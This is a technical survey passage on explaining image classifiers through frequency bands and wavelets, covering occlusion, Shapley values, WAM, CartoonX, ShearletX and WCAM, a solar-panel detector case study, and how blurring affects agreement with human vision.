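Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, applied occlusion to the spectrum instead of the pixels. Their Occluded Frequency score for a component i is

O(i) = S(x) − S(x without component i),

where S is the raw class score. They use the cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform with no imaginary part, and remove all components of the same frequency together.

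In a comparison of ResNets with standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the lowest frequency mattered most in every network. The adversarially trained networks had importance scores close to zero at middle and high frequencies, while the standard network also relied on those frequencies. In one example photograph, a person could hardly see the effect of removing the components that scored highest for the standard network.

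Wang and colleagues also argue that attackers should target high frequencies, because the total change in pixel values is always at least as large as the change in the lowest Fourier coefficient. But the same inequality holds for every other coefficient, so it gives no reason to target high frequencies. They also measured where attacks change an image by dividing each coefficient's change by its original size. A change of 0.1 is then 1% of a coefficient of 10 but 100% of a coefficient of 0.1. Photographs have small coefficients at high frequencies, so this measure, unlike the occlusion scores, would make an attack that changed all frequencies equally look concentrated there.

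Removing one band at a time can miss evidence when another band is enough for the classifier on its own. Suppose a classifier recognises a zebra from either its stripes in one band or its outline in another, and gives a score of 1 if at least one is present. Removing either band alone leaves the score at 1, so both get an importance of zero. If the classifier instead needs both, each gets an importance of 1, so the importances add up to 2 even though the score is only 1.

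### Shapley values for frequency bands

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, solve this by adding the bands in every possible order and averaging the change that each one causes. For n bands, with v(S) as the score when only the set of bands S is present, band i gets

φ(i) = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In both zebra examples, stripes and outline get 0.5 each.

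de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, apply this to Fourier components. To leave out a band, they replace it with the same band from other images in the dataset and average the classifier's probability for the class. Grouping components into bands makes the calculation feasible. With 25 bands there are about 33.6 million possible sets, which is still a lot but far fewer than for the 50,176 components of a 224-by-224 image.

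On CIFAR-10, the standard network was sensitive to high frequencies, while an adversarially trained one relied mainly on low ones. In one example, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 made the standard network misclassify a horse as a ship, while the robust network still classified it as a horse. Shapley values attributed the standard network's mistake to high frequencies. A comparison of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 25 frequency bands, gave similar results.

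They also explained a ResNet-50 trained to recognise textures such as "banded" and "woven". Integrated Gradients maps gave little idea of whether colour, shape or texture mattered. The Fourier explanations had clear peaks at the frequencies of the regular patterns in each image.

Over a dataset, these values add up to the average probability that the network gives the right class, minus what it would give if images and labels were matched at random. They therefore describe how much of the network's performance each band accounts for. But the test images combine the broad shapes of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and a network may react to them differently than it would to a real photograph.

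### Useful frequencies and used frequencies

A frequency can contain evidence about the class even if a particular network doesn't use it. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024), which also computes Shapley values for frequency bands, trained networks on images that took either their high or their low frequencies from the labelled image and the rest from randomly chosen training images. Either set of frequencies was enough for high training accuracy, but networks that learned from high frequencies generalised poorly to new images. This experiment shows which frequencies contain usable evidence about the class. To find out which ones an existing network uses, we have to change its input while keeping its weights fixed.

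*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tests a convolutional network that identifies which of 25 image generators produced a picture. The network's accuracy remained high when the researchers removed low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, but collapsed when they removed high frequencies.

They then tested the same idea in reverse. They took the low frequencies of one image, the host, and added the high frequencies of a generated image, the donor:

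x̃ = low-pass(host) + α · high-pass(donor).

The researchers separated coarse content from fine detail at 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 56 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. The host could be a real photograph, a picture from another generator or a plain grey field, so only the donor's fine detail linked the new image to the donor's generator. The transplant still had an effect, though a weaker one, when the researchers scrambled the positions of the fine detail. Few studies of ordinary object classifiers both remove a frequency band to see whether the network needs it and transplant the band to see whether it is enough to produce the prediction.

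A network that can keep its prediction with a small share of an image's Fourier components does not necessarily rely on a few special features, because those components may contain most of the picture. In *Fourier Feature Attribution* (2025), 8% of the Fourier features were enough to preserve a vision transformer's prediction for 80% of ImageNet samples. For a 224-by-224 image, 8% is about 4,000 components. The energy of photographs is so concentrated at low frequencies that 4,000 well-chosen components can reproduce much of the visible picture.

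### What Fourier bands lose

Each Fourier wave covers the whole image, so a band's score doesn't show where in the image its evidence is. The rows 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 have the same amplitude at every frequency. In a photograph of a cow on grass, the cow's hair and the blades of grass might both have frequencies near 50 cycles per image. Removing that band would weaken both, and a drop in the score wouldn't show which one the classifier used.

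Removing a wave can also add patterns where there were none. The first row contains 0.5 times the alternating wave. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. The stripes on the left are now half as strong, and the right half, which was blank, now has stripes too. If the score changes, either the weakened stripes or the new ones could be responsible.

### Wavelets

A wavelet is a short ripple that covers only part of an image, so its coefficient has both a scale and a position. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, uses only averages and differences. Take the row

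1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The averages of neighbouring pairs are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1. Half the difference within each pair is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so all the fine detail is on the left. Repeating the step on the four averages gives averages of 0.5 and 0.5, and half-differences of 0 and −0.5. The −0.5 comes from the wider step on the right, from 0, 0 to 1, 1. Repeating it once more gives an overall average of 0.5 and a half-difference of 0.

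The eight pixels have become eight coefficients: one average, one difference at the coarsest scale, two at the middle scale and four at the finest. We can recover every pixel by adding and subtracting these coefficients. If we set the four finest coefficients to zero and rebuild the row, we get 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 1, 1. This removes the stripes without changing the right half, which the Fourier removal did change.

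In two dimensions, each scale has separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. For a 224-pixel image, the scales correspond roughly to these frequencies:

| Scale of detail | Cycles per image |
|---|---|
| 1–2 pixels | 56–112 |
| 2–4 pixels | 28–56 |
| 4–8 pixels | 14–28 |
| above 8 pixels | below 14 |

Wavelets show where a pattern is but give a less precise measure of its frequency. Each scale covers a factor of two in frequency, so patterns of 60 and 100 cycles fall into the same one. A pattern's scale can also change when the pattern shifts. For example, the pixel row 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 has all its Haar detail at the second-finest scale, but shifted by one pixel, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, it has all its detail at the finest scale. Smoother wavelets reduce this effect but don't remove it, so a scale measured for one object in one image is less certain than an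 average over many images.

### The Wavelet Attribution Method

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. If z = W(x) is the wavelet transform of the image x, and W⁻¹ turns coefficients back into pixels, their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) scores the coefficients by

γ(z) = |∂S/∂z| = |∂S/∂x · ∂W⁻¹(z)/∂z|.

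This is the wavelet transform of the signed input gradient, at least for wavelets that preserve lengths, by the same chain-rule argument as for Fourier waves. WAM therefore contains no information that the gradient lacks. Its advantage comes from taking absolute values after the transform instead of before.

Suppose a linear classifier has the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The usual absolute gradient is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which looks like a response to a broad bright area. WAM, using length-preserving Haar coefficients, gives 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 at the finest scale and zero at every other scale. This shows that the classifier responds to fine detail on the left.

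In practice, the researchers use two smoother versions. One adds noise, like SmoothGrad. The other follows Integrated Gradients, with all coefficients starting at zero:

γ = z · ∫₀¹ ∂S(W⁻¹(αz))/∂z dα.

The researchers recommend the noise version for finding important details within a scale and the integrated version for comparing scales. This makes sense because the integrated version multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to each pattern by the amount of that pattern in the photograph.

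The main example is a photograph of an elephant, whose trunk and ears matter at several scales. The map highlights skin texture at fine scales, contours at intermediate scales, and broad edges at coarse scales. The reconstruction needs no fine detail in the background. A pixel map could also highlight the trunk and ears, but it would combine these three kinds of evidence into one value per pixel.

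### WAM's scores

The researchers tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for a ResNet:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.154 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.228 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.279 | 0.134 | 0.141 |
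| WAM, noise version | 0.557 | 0.119 | 0.438 | 0.215 |
| WAM, integrated version | 0.422 | 0.078 | 0.344 | 0.170 |

WAM's lead in insertion minus deletion is very large, and it was similar on the other three networks. But the tests for WAM add and remove wavelet coefficients, whereas the tests for the older methods use pixels. Unlike a few scattered pixels, a few large wavelet coefficients can reproduce a recognisable photograph, which is why they are useful for image compression. Ranking the coefficients by size, without using the classifier, might therefore also give a good insertion score, but the comparison doesn't include this control. On μFidelity, WAM had no advantage.

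In another check, Kasmi and colleagues report that WAM's image scores were the same to eight decimal places with three different wavelets, which is hard to reconcile with this procedure. Removing a coefficient of the blocky Haar wavelet should change an image differently from removing a coefficient of a smoother wavelet, so the scores should differ at least slightly. The check may not have varied the wavelet as intended.

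A localisation test avoids the problem. On photographs with boxes around the objects, the highest point of the map fell on the right object about 60% of the time with either version of WAM on a ResNet, compared with 48% for Grad-CAM and 43% for SmoothGrad. This is evidence that WAM finds the right places in an image, but the test doesn't check whether it finds the right scales.

### Standard and robust networks at each scale

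To compare networks, the researchers added up the importance of all coefficients at each scale, rescaled the totals for each image and averaged over 1,000 images. A standard ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did. This result agrees with the Fourier studies, and the method doesn't require searching for the right filter.

The totals for a single network are harder to interpret. The finest scale has three quarters of the coefficients, so it would get 75% of the total if every coefficient were equally important. The integrated version shifts the total toward coarse scales because it multiplies by the photograph's own coefficients, which are larger at those scales. The researchers also reset a ResNet-18's weights to their initial values layer by layer, and note that even untrained networks tend to put more importance on coarse scales. A profile that favours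 coarse scales is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to use shape. Differences between two networks with the same architecture and test images are more informative, because these effects largely apply to both.

### Why pixel masks can't separate overlapping patterns

A pixel mask has one number per pixel, but a pixel's value can be the sum of several patterns. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 is the sum of a uniform brightness of 0.5 and stripes of ±0.1. If the classifier uses only the stripes, a smooth mask can't isolate them, because it has nearly the same value at neighbouring pixels and so keeps or removes brightness and stripes together. A wavelet mask can set the average to zero and keep the differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes 96% of the row's energy but leaves the stripes intact.

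A pixel mask that isn't smooth can add patterns to the image. For example, a mask of 1, 0, 1, 0 turns a plain grey row of pixels with value 0.5 into 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, which has stripes that the original image lacks. Fong and Vedaldi made their masks smooth to prevent such artefacts, but a smooth mask also keeps whatever lies near the relevant detail.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this trade-off by optimising a mask on wavelet coefficients. Its method, CartoonX, looks for a small set of coefficients that preserves the classifier's output when random noise replaces the rest. At each scale, the noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph's coefficients. Turning the selected coefficients back into pixels gives a picture with smooth areas and sharp edges, a little like a cartoon. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth, but they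 can't preserve edges.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, a successor to CartoonX that replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated ripples at many angles. Edges are long and thin, so a few shearlets can represent an edge that would need many wavelets. ShearletX also penalises the total brightness of the explanation, because CartoonX often left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed most of the child, which suggests that the network doesn't need a player to recognise the instrument. In another photograph, a network had misclassified clothes hangers as a crab, and the explanation showed the crab-like shape that led to the error.

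### Measuring artificial edges

The artefacts that Kolek and colleagues measure are edges that appear in the explanation but not in the photograph. Their hallucination score is

(edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the photograph) / (edge pixels in the photograph).

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.05. In one example, a pixel mask without a smoothness constraint produced an entire artificial barn, which the classifier labelled as a barn.

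On 500 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores and smooth pixel masks had scores close to zero. ShearletX's scores were moderately higher than those of the smooth masks but far below those of the unconstrained ones. The researchers also prove that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. Edges in such an image correspond to coefficients that shrink slowly as the scale gets finer, and multiplying coefficients by a bounded mask can't make them shrink more slowly. Real images have a finest scale, so the guarantee holds only approximately. It also doesn't rule out other changes, such as distorted colours in ShearletX explanations that don't matter to the classifier.

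The ShearletX paper measures how efficient an explanation is by dividing the share of the class probability it retains by the share of the image's information it retains. ShearletX scored higher than smooth pixel masks with all three measures of information tested, but took about five times as long. However, an explanation can score well while retaining little of the class probability. One that keeps 10% of the probability with 1% of the information scores 10, which is higher than the score of 9 for one that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information.

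All of these masks find evidence that is sufficient for a prediction, but the network may have used other evidence too. Kasmi and colleagues also optimised wavelet masks and could remove up to 90% of the coefficients without lowering the class score. The remaining images were mostly textures and edges, with little colour. These were evidently enough for their standard ResNet, but it may also use colour when colour is available.

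### The rooftop solar-panel detector

In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to detect solar panels in Google aerial images reduced to 20 centimetres per pixel. On new images of this kind, the model detected 99% of the panels and correctly rejected 98% of the images without one. It detected only 32% of the panels in photographs of the same sites, at the same resolution, from IGN, the French mapping agency. Its performance did not change on Google images from outside France, so the drop came from how the photographs were taken and processed rather than from the scenery.

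The researchers first tried Grad-CAM. When the detector found a panel, the map highlighted a small area around it. When it raised a false alarm, the map highlighted something that resembled a panel, such as a shade house of similar colour and shape or a grooved veranda roof. When it missed a panel, the map highlighted no particular area. The maps showed which parts of the image the detector relied on, but not why it mistook a veranda for a panel or no longer recognised a real one. On a ResNet-50, one Grad-CAM cell is 32 pixels across, or 6.4 metres of ground at this resolution, so the map is far too coarse to show the pattern of lines on a panel.

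They therefore used an earlier wavelet method, the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), from Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*. It needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the photograph.
2. Weaken different parts of the transform, using many masks of 28 by 28 values.
3. Turn each masked transform back into an image and run the classifier on it.
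4. For each of the 784 parts, estimate the total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that involves that part, alone or in combination with others.

In a photograph of a fox, for example, the ear mattered at scales of 1–2 pixels, probably because of its fur, and at 2–4 pixels because of its shape. The hind leg mattered only at 4–8 pixels.

One of the solar photographs shows a panel in the centre and a swimming pool at the bottom left. The WCAM highlights both when scale is ignored. Separating the scales shows that the panel matters at three of them, from small details within the modules to the whole group of modules, while the pool matters only at 4–8 pixels, or about 0.8 to 1.6 metres at 20 centimetres per pixel.

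A smooth map would probably have shown two soft blobs. A viewer might reasonably have concluded that the detector confuses pools with panels, or that it has learned that houses with pools often have panels too. A plain gradient map would probably have shown speckle on both objects and on much of the surroundings. A viewer might have taken the speckle on the panel for a response to the thin lines between its cells, and the speckle on the pool for a response to ripples in the water. The viewer would be partly right about the panel but wrong about the pool, because the WCAM found nothing important on the pool at the two finest scales. The detector responded to something larger there, perhaps the pool's rim.

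The WCAM doesn't show whether the pool made the detector more or less confident, because Sobol indices don't show the direction of an effect. For example, if two independent parts A and B vary equally, the indices are 90% for A and 10% for B in both 3A + B and 3A − B. To find the direction, the researchers could have removed the pool's 4–8 pixel detail and checked whether the probability of a panel rose or fell. The exact scale is also uncertain because of the alignment problem, although a one-pixel shift matters less at 4–8 pixels than at the finest scale.

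### Why the detector failed on new photographs

In some photographs where the detector stopped detecting a panel, it had relied on the panel's grid pattern at 4–8 pixels, which was no longer clear in the IGN version. In others, it began to respond to objects next to the panel. Across 4,321 pairs of photographs, the detector's probability changed more when the two versions differed more in their coarse content, above 8 pixels (correlation −0.41 between similarity and change). Changes in the WCAM's scale profile correlated only weakly with changes in the prediction (0.18, p = 0.19). The researchers interpret this as support for the method, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

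Retraining the detector with less access to fine detail was a more convincing test. Blurring removed the 10 to 20 centimetre details that appear in Google images but not in IGN ones. A second version also deleted a random 20% of the wavelet coefficients at chosen scales. The table gives the results on IGN photographs.

| Training | Panels found | Panel-free images rejected | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
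| Standard | 30% | 96% | 0.44 |
| RandAugment, the best existing remedy | 37% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Blurring | 98% | 49% | 0.74 |
| Blurring and wavelet deletion | 47% | 87% | 0.58 |
| Standard, on IGN photographs | 96% | 82% | 0.88 |

The F1 score combines the share of panels found with the share of alarms that are correct. Blurring gave the best score of the remedies, but the detector then raised an alarm for half of the images without a panel. Some of the fine detail had evidently helped it reject lookalikes. The combined method was a compromise, and neither method worked nearly as well as training on the right photographs. Reliance on fine detail was therefore part of the problem, but removing that detail didn't fully solve it.

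In one case, the detector recognised a panel in a noisy photograph but missed it in a cleaner one. A later analysis with WAM indicated that the detector had relied on background noise at the finest scale, and Kasmi and colleagues infer that the network had learned a fragile representation. Adding similar noise to the clean photograph would have tested this explanation directly.

### Frequency shortcuts

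Reliance on noise would be an example of a frequency shortcut, in which a network classifies images by a frequency that happens to distinguish a class in the training data. Summarising research presented at the ICCV conference in 2023, Kasmi and colleagues write that such shortcuts depend on context, because networks tend to favour whichever frequency is most distinctive. If all the ship photographs in a dataset came from a camera that blurred slightly, a network could learn to treat a lack of fine detail as evidence for "ship". If the ships had unusually clear rigging, the same network might learn to rely on fine lines instead.

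Shortcuts can therefore be at low frequencies as well as high ones, and the architecture alone isn't enough to predict them. An attribution map would be a poor way to find the blur shortcut, because blur affects the whole photograph and there is no particular region to highlight. Sharpening or blurring the test images and checking whether the predicted class changes would be much more likely to reveal it.

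### Blurring the input and agreement with people

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (February 2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues showed how much a simple blur can change what a large network responds to. They used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on images with captions, without retraining it, and compared its answers with those of people who saw each test image for 200 milliseconds. Many of the images had distortions such as added noise or inverted colours.

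The comparison has three measures. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Error consistency measures whether the network and people get the same images wrong more than their accuracies would produce by chance. If both are right on 75% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images. If the actual figure is 70%, error consistency is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2.

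| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, resized to 64 by 64 pixels and back | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, it halves the strength of patterns at about 17 cycles per image and reduces those at 50 cycles to 0.2% of their original strength. Among answers that matched either shape or texture, the blur cut the share that matched texture from 40% to 4%. The network could therefore already use shape, but it often relied on texture when both were available. The blur also lowered accuracy by six percentage points, so the frequencies it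 removed contained useful evidence.

When Wolff and colleagues used an algorithm to set how strongly to weaken each frequency, the result was also a low-pass filter. They optimised and tested it on the same images, so its slightly higher error consistency may partly reflect overfitting. They suggest that blurring works because it resembles what the eye and the early stages of vision do to a briefly presented image. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur.

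Some of the improvement may come from the loss of accuracy. Two classifiers can make the same errors only if they make about the same number, and the blur lowered the network's accuracy to exactly the human level. However, most of the tested models became more consistent with people after some blurring, and OpenCLIP had already improved considerably at an accuracy of 0.75. Shape bias can also rise because a network gets more images wrong, since the measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. But the drop in accuracy was probably too small to explain most of the change.

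Blurring the photograph and blurring the attribution map both produce smooth maps, but the maps explain different predictions. For a blur B and class score S, a classifier that first blurs its input x has the gradient B∇S(Bx), which describes a prediction made without fine texture. Smoothing the original classifier's gradient gives B∇S(x), which describes a prediction that may have used fine texture, so the smooth map can hide the evidence that decided the class.
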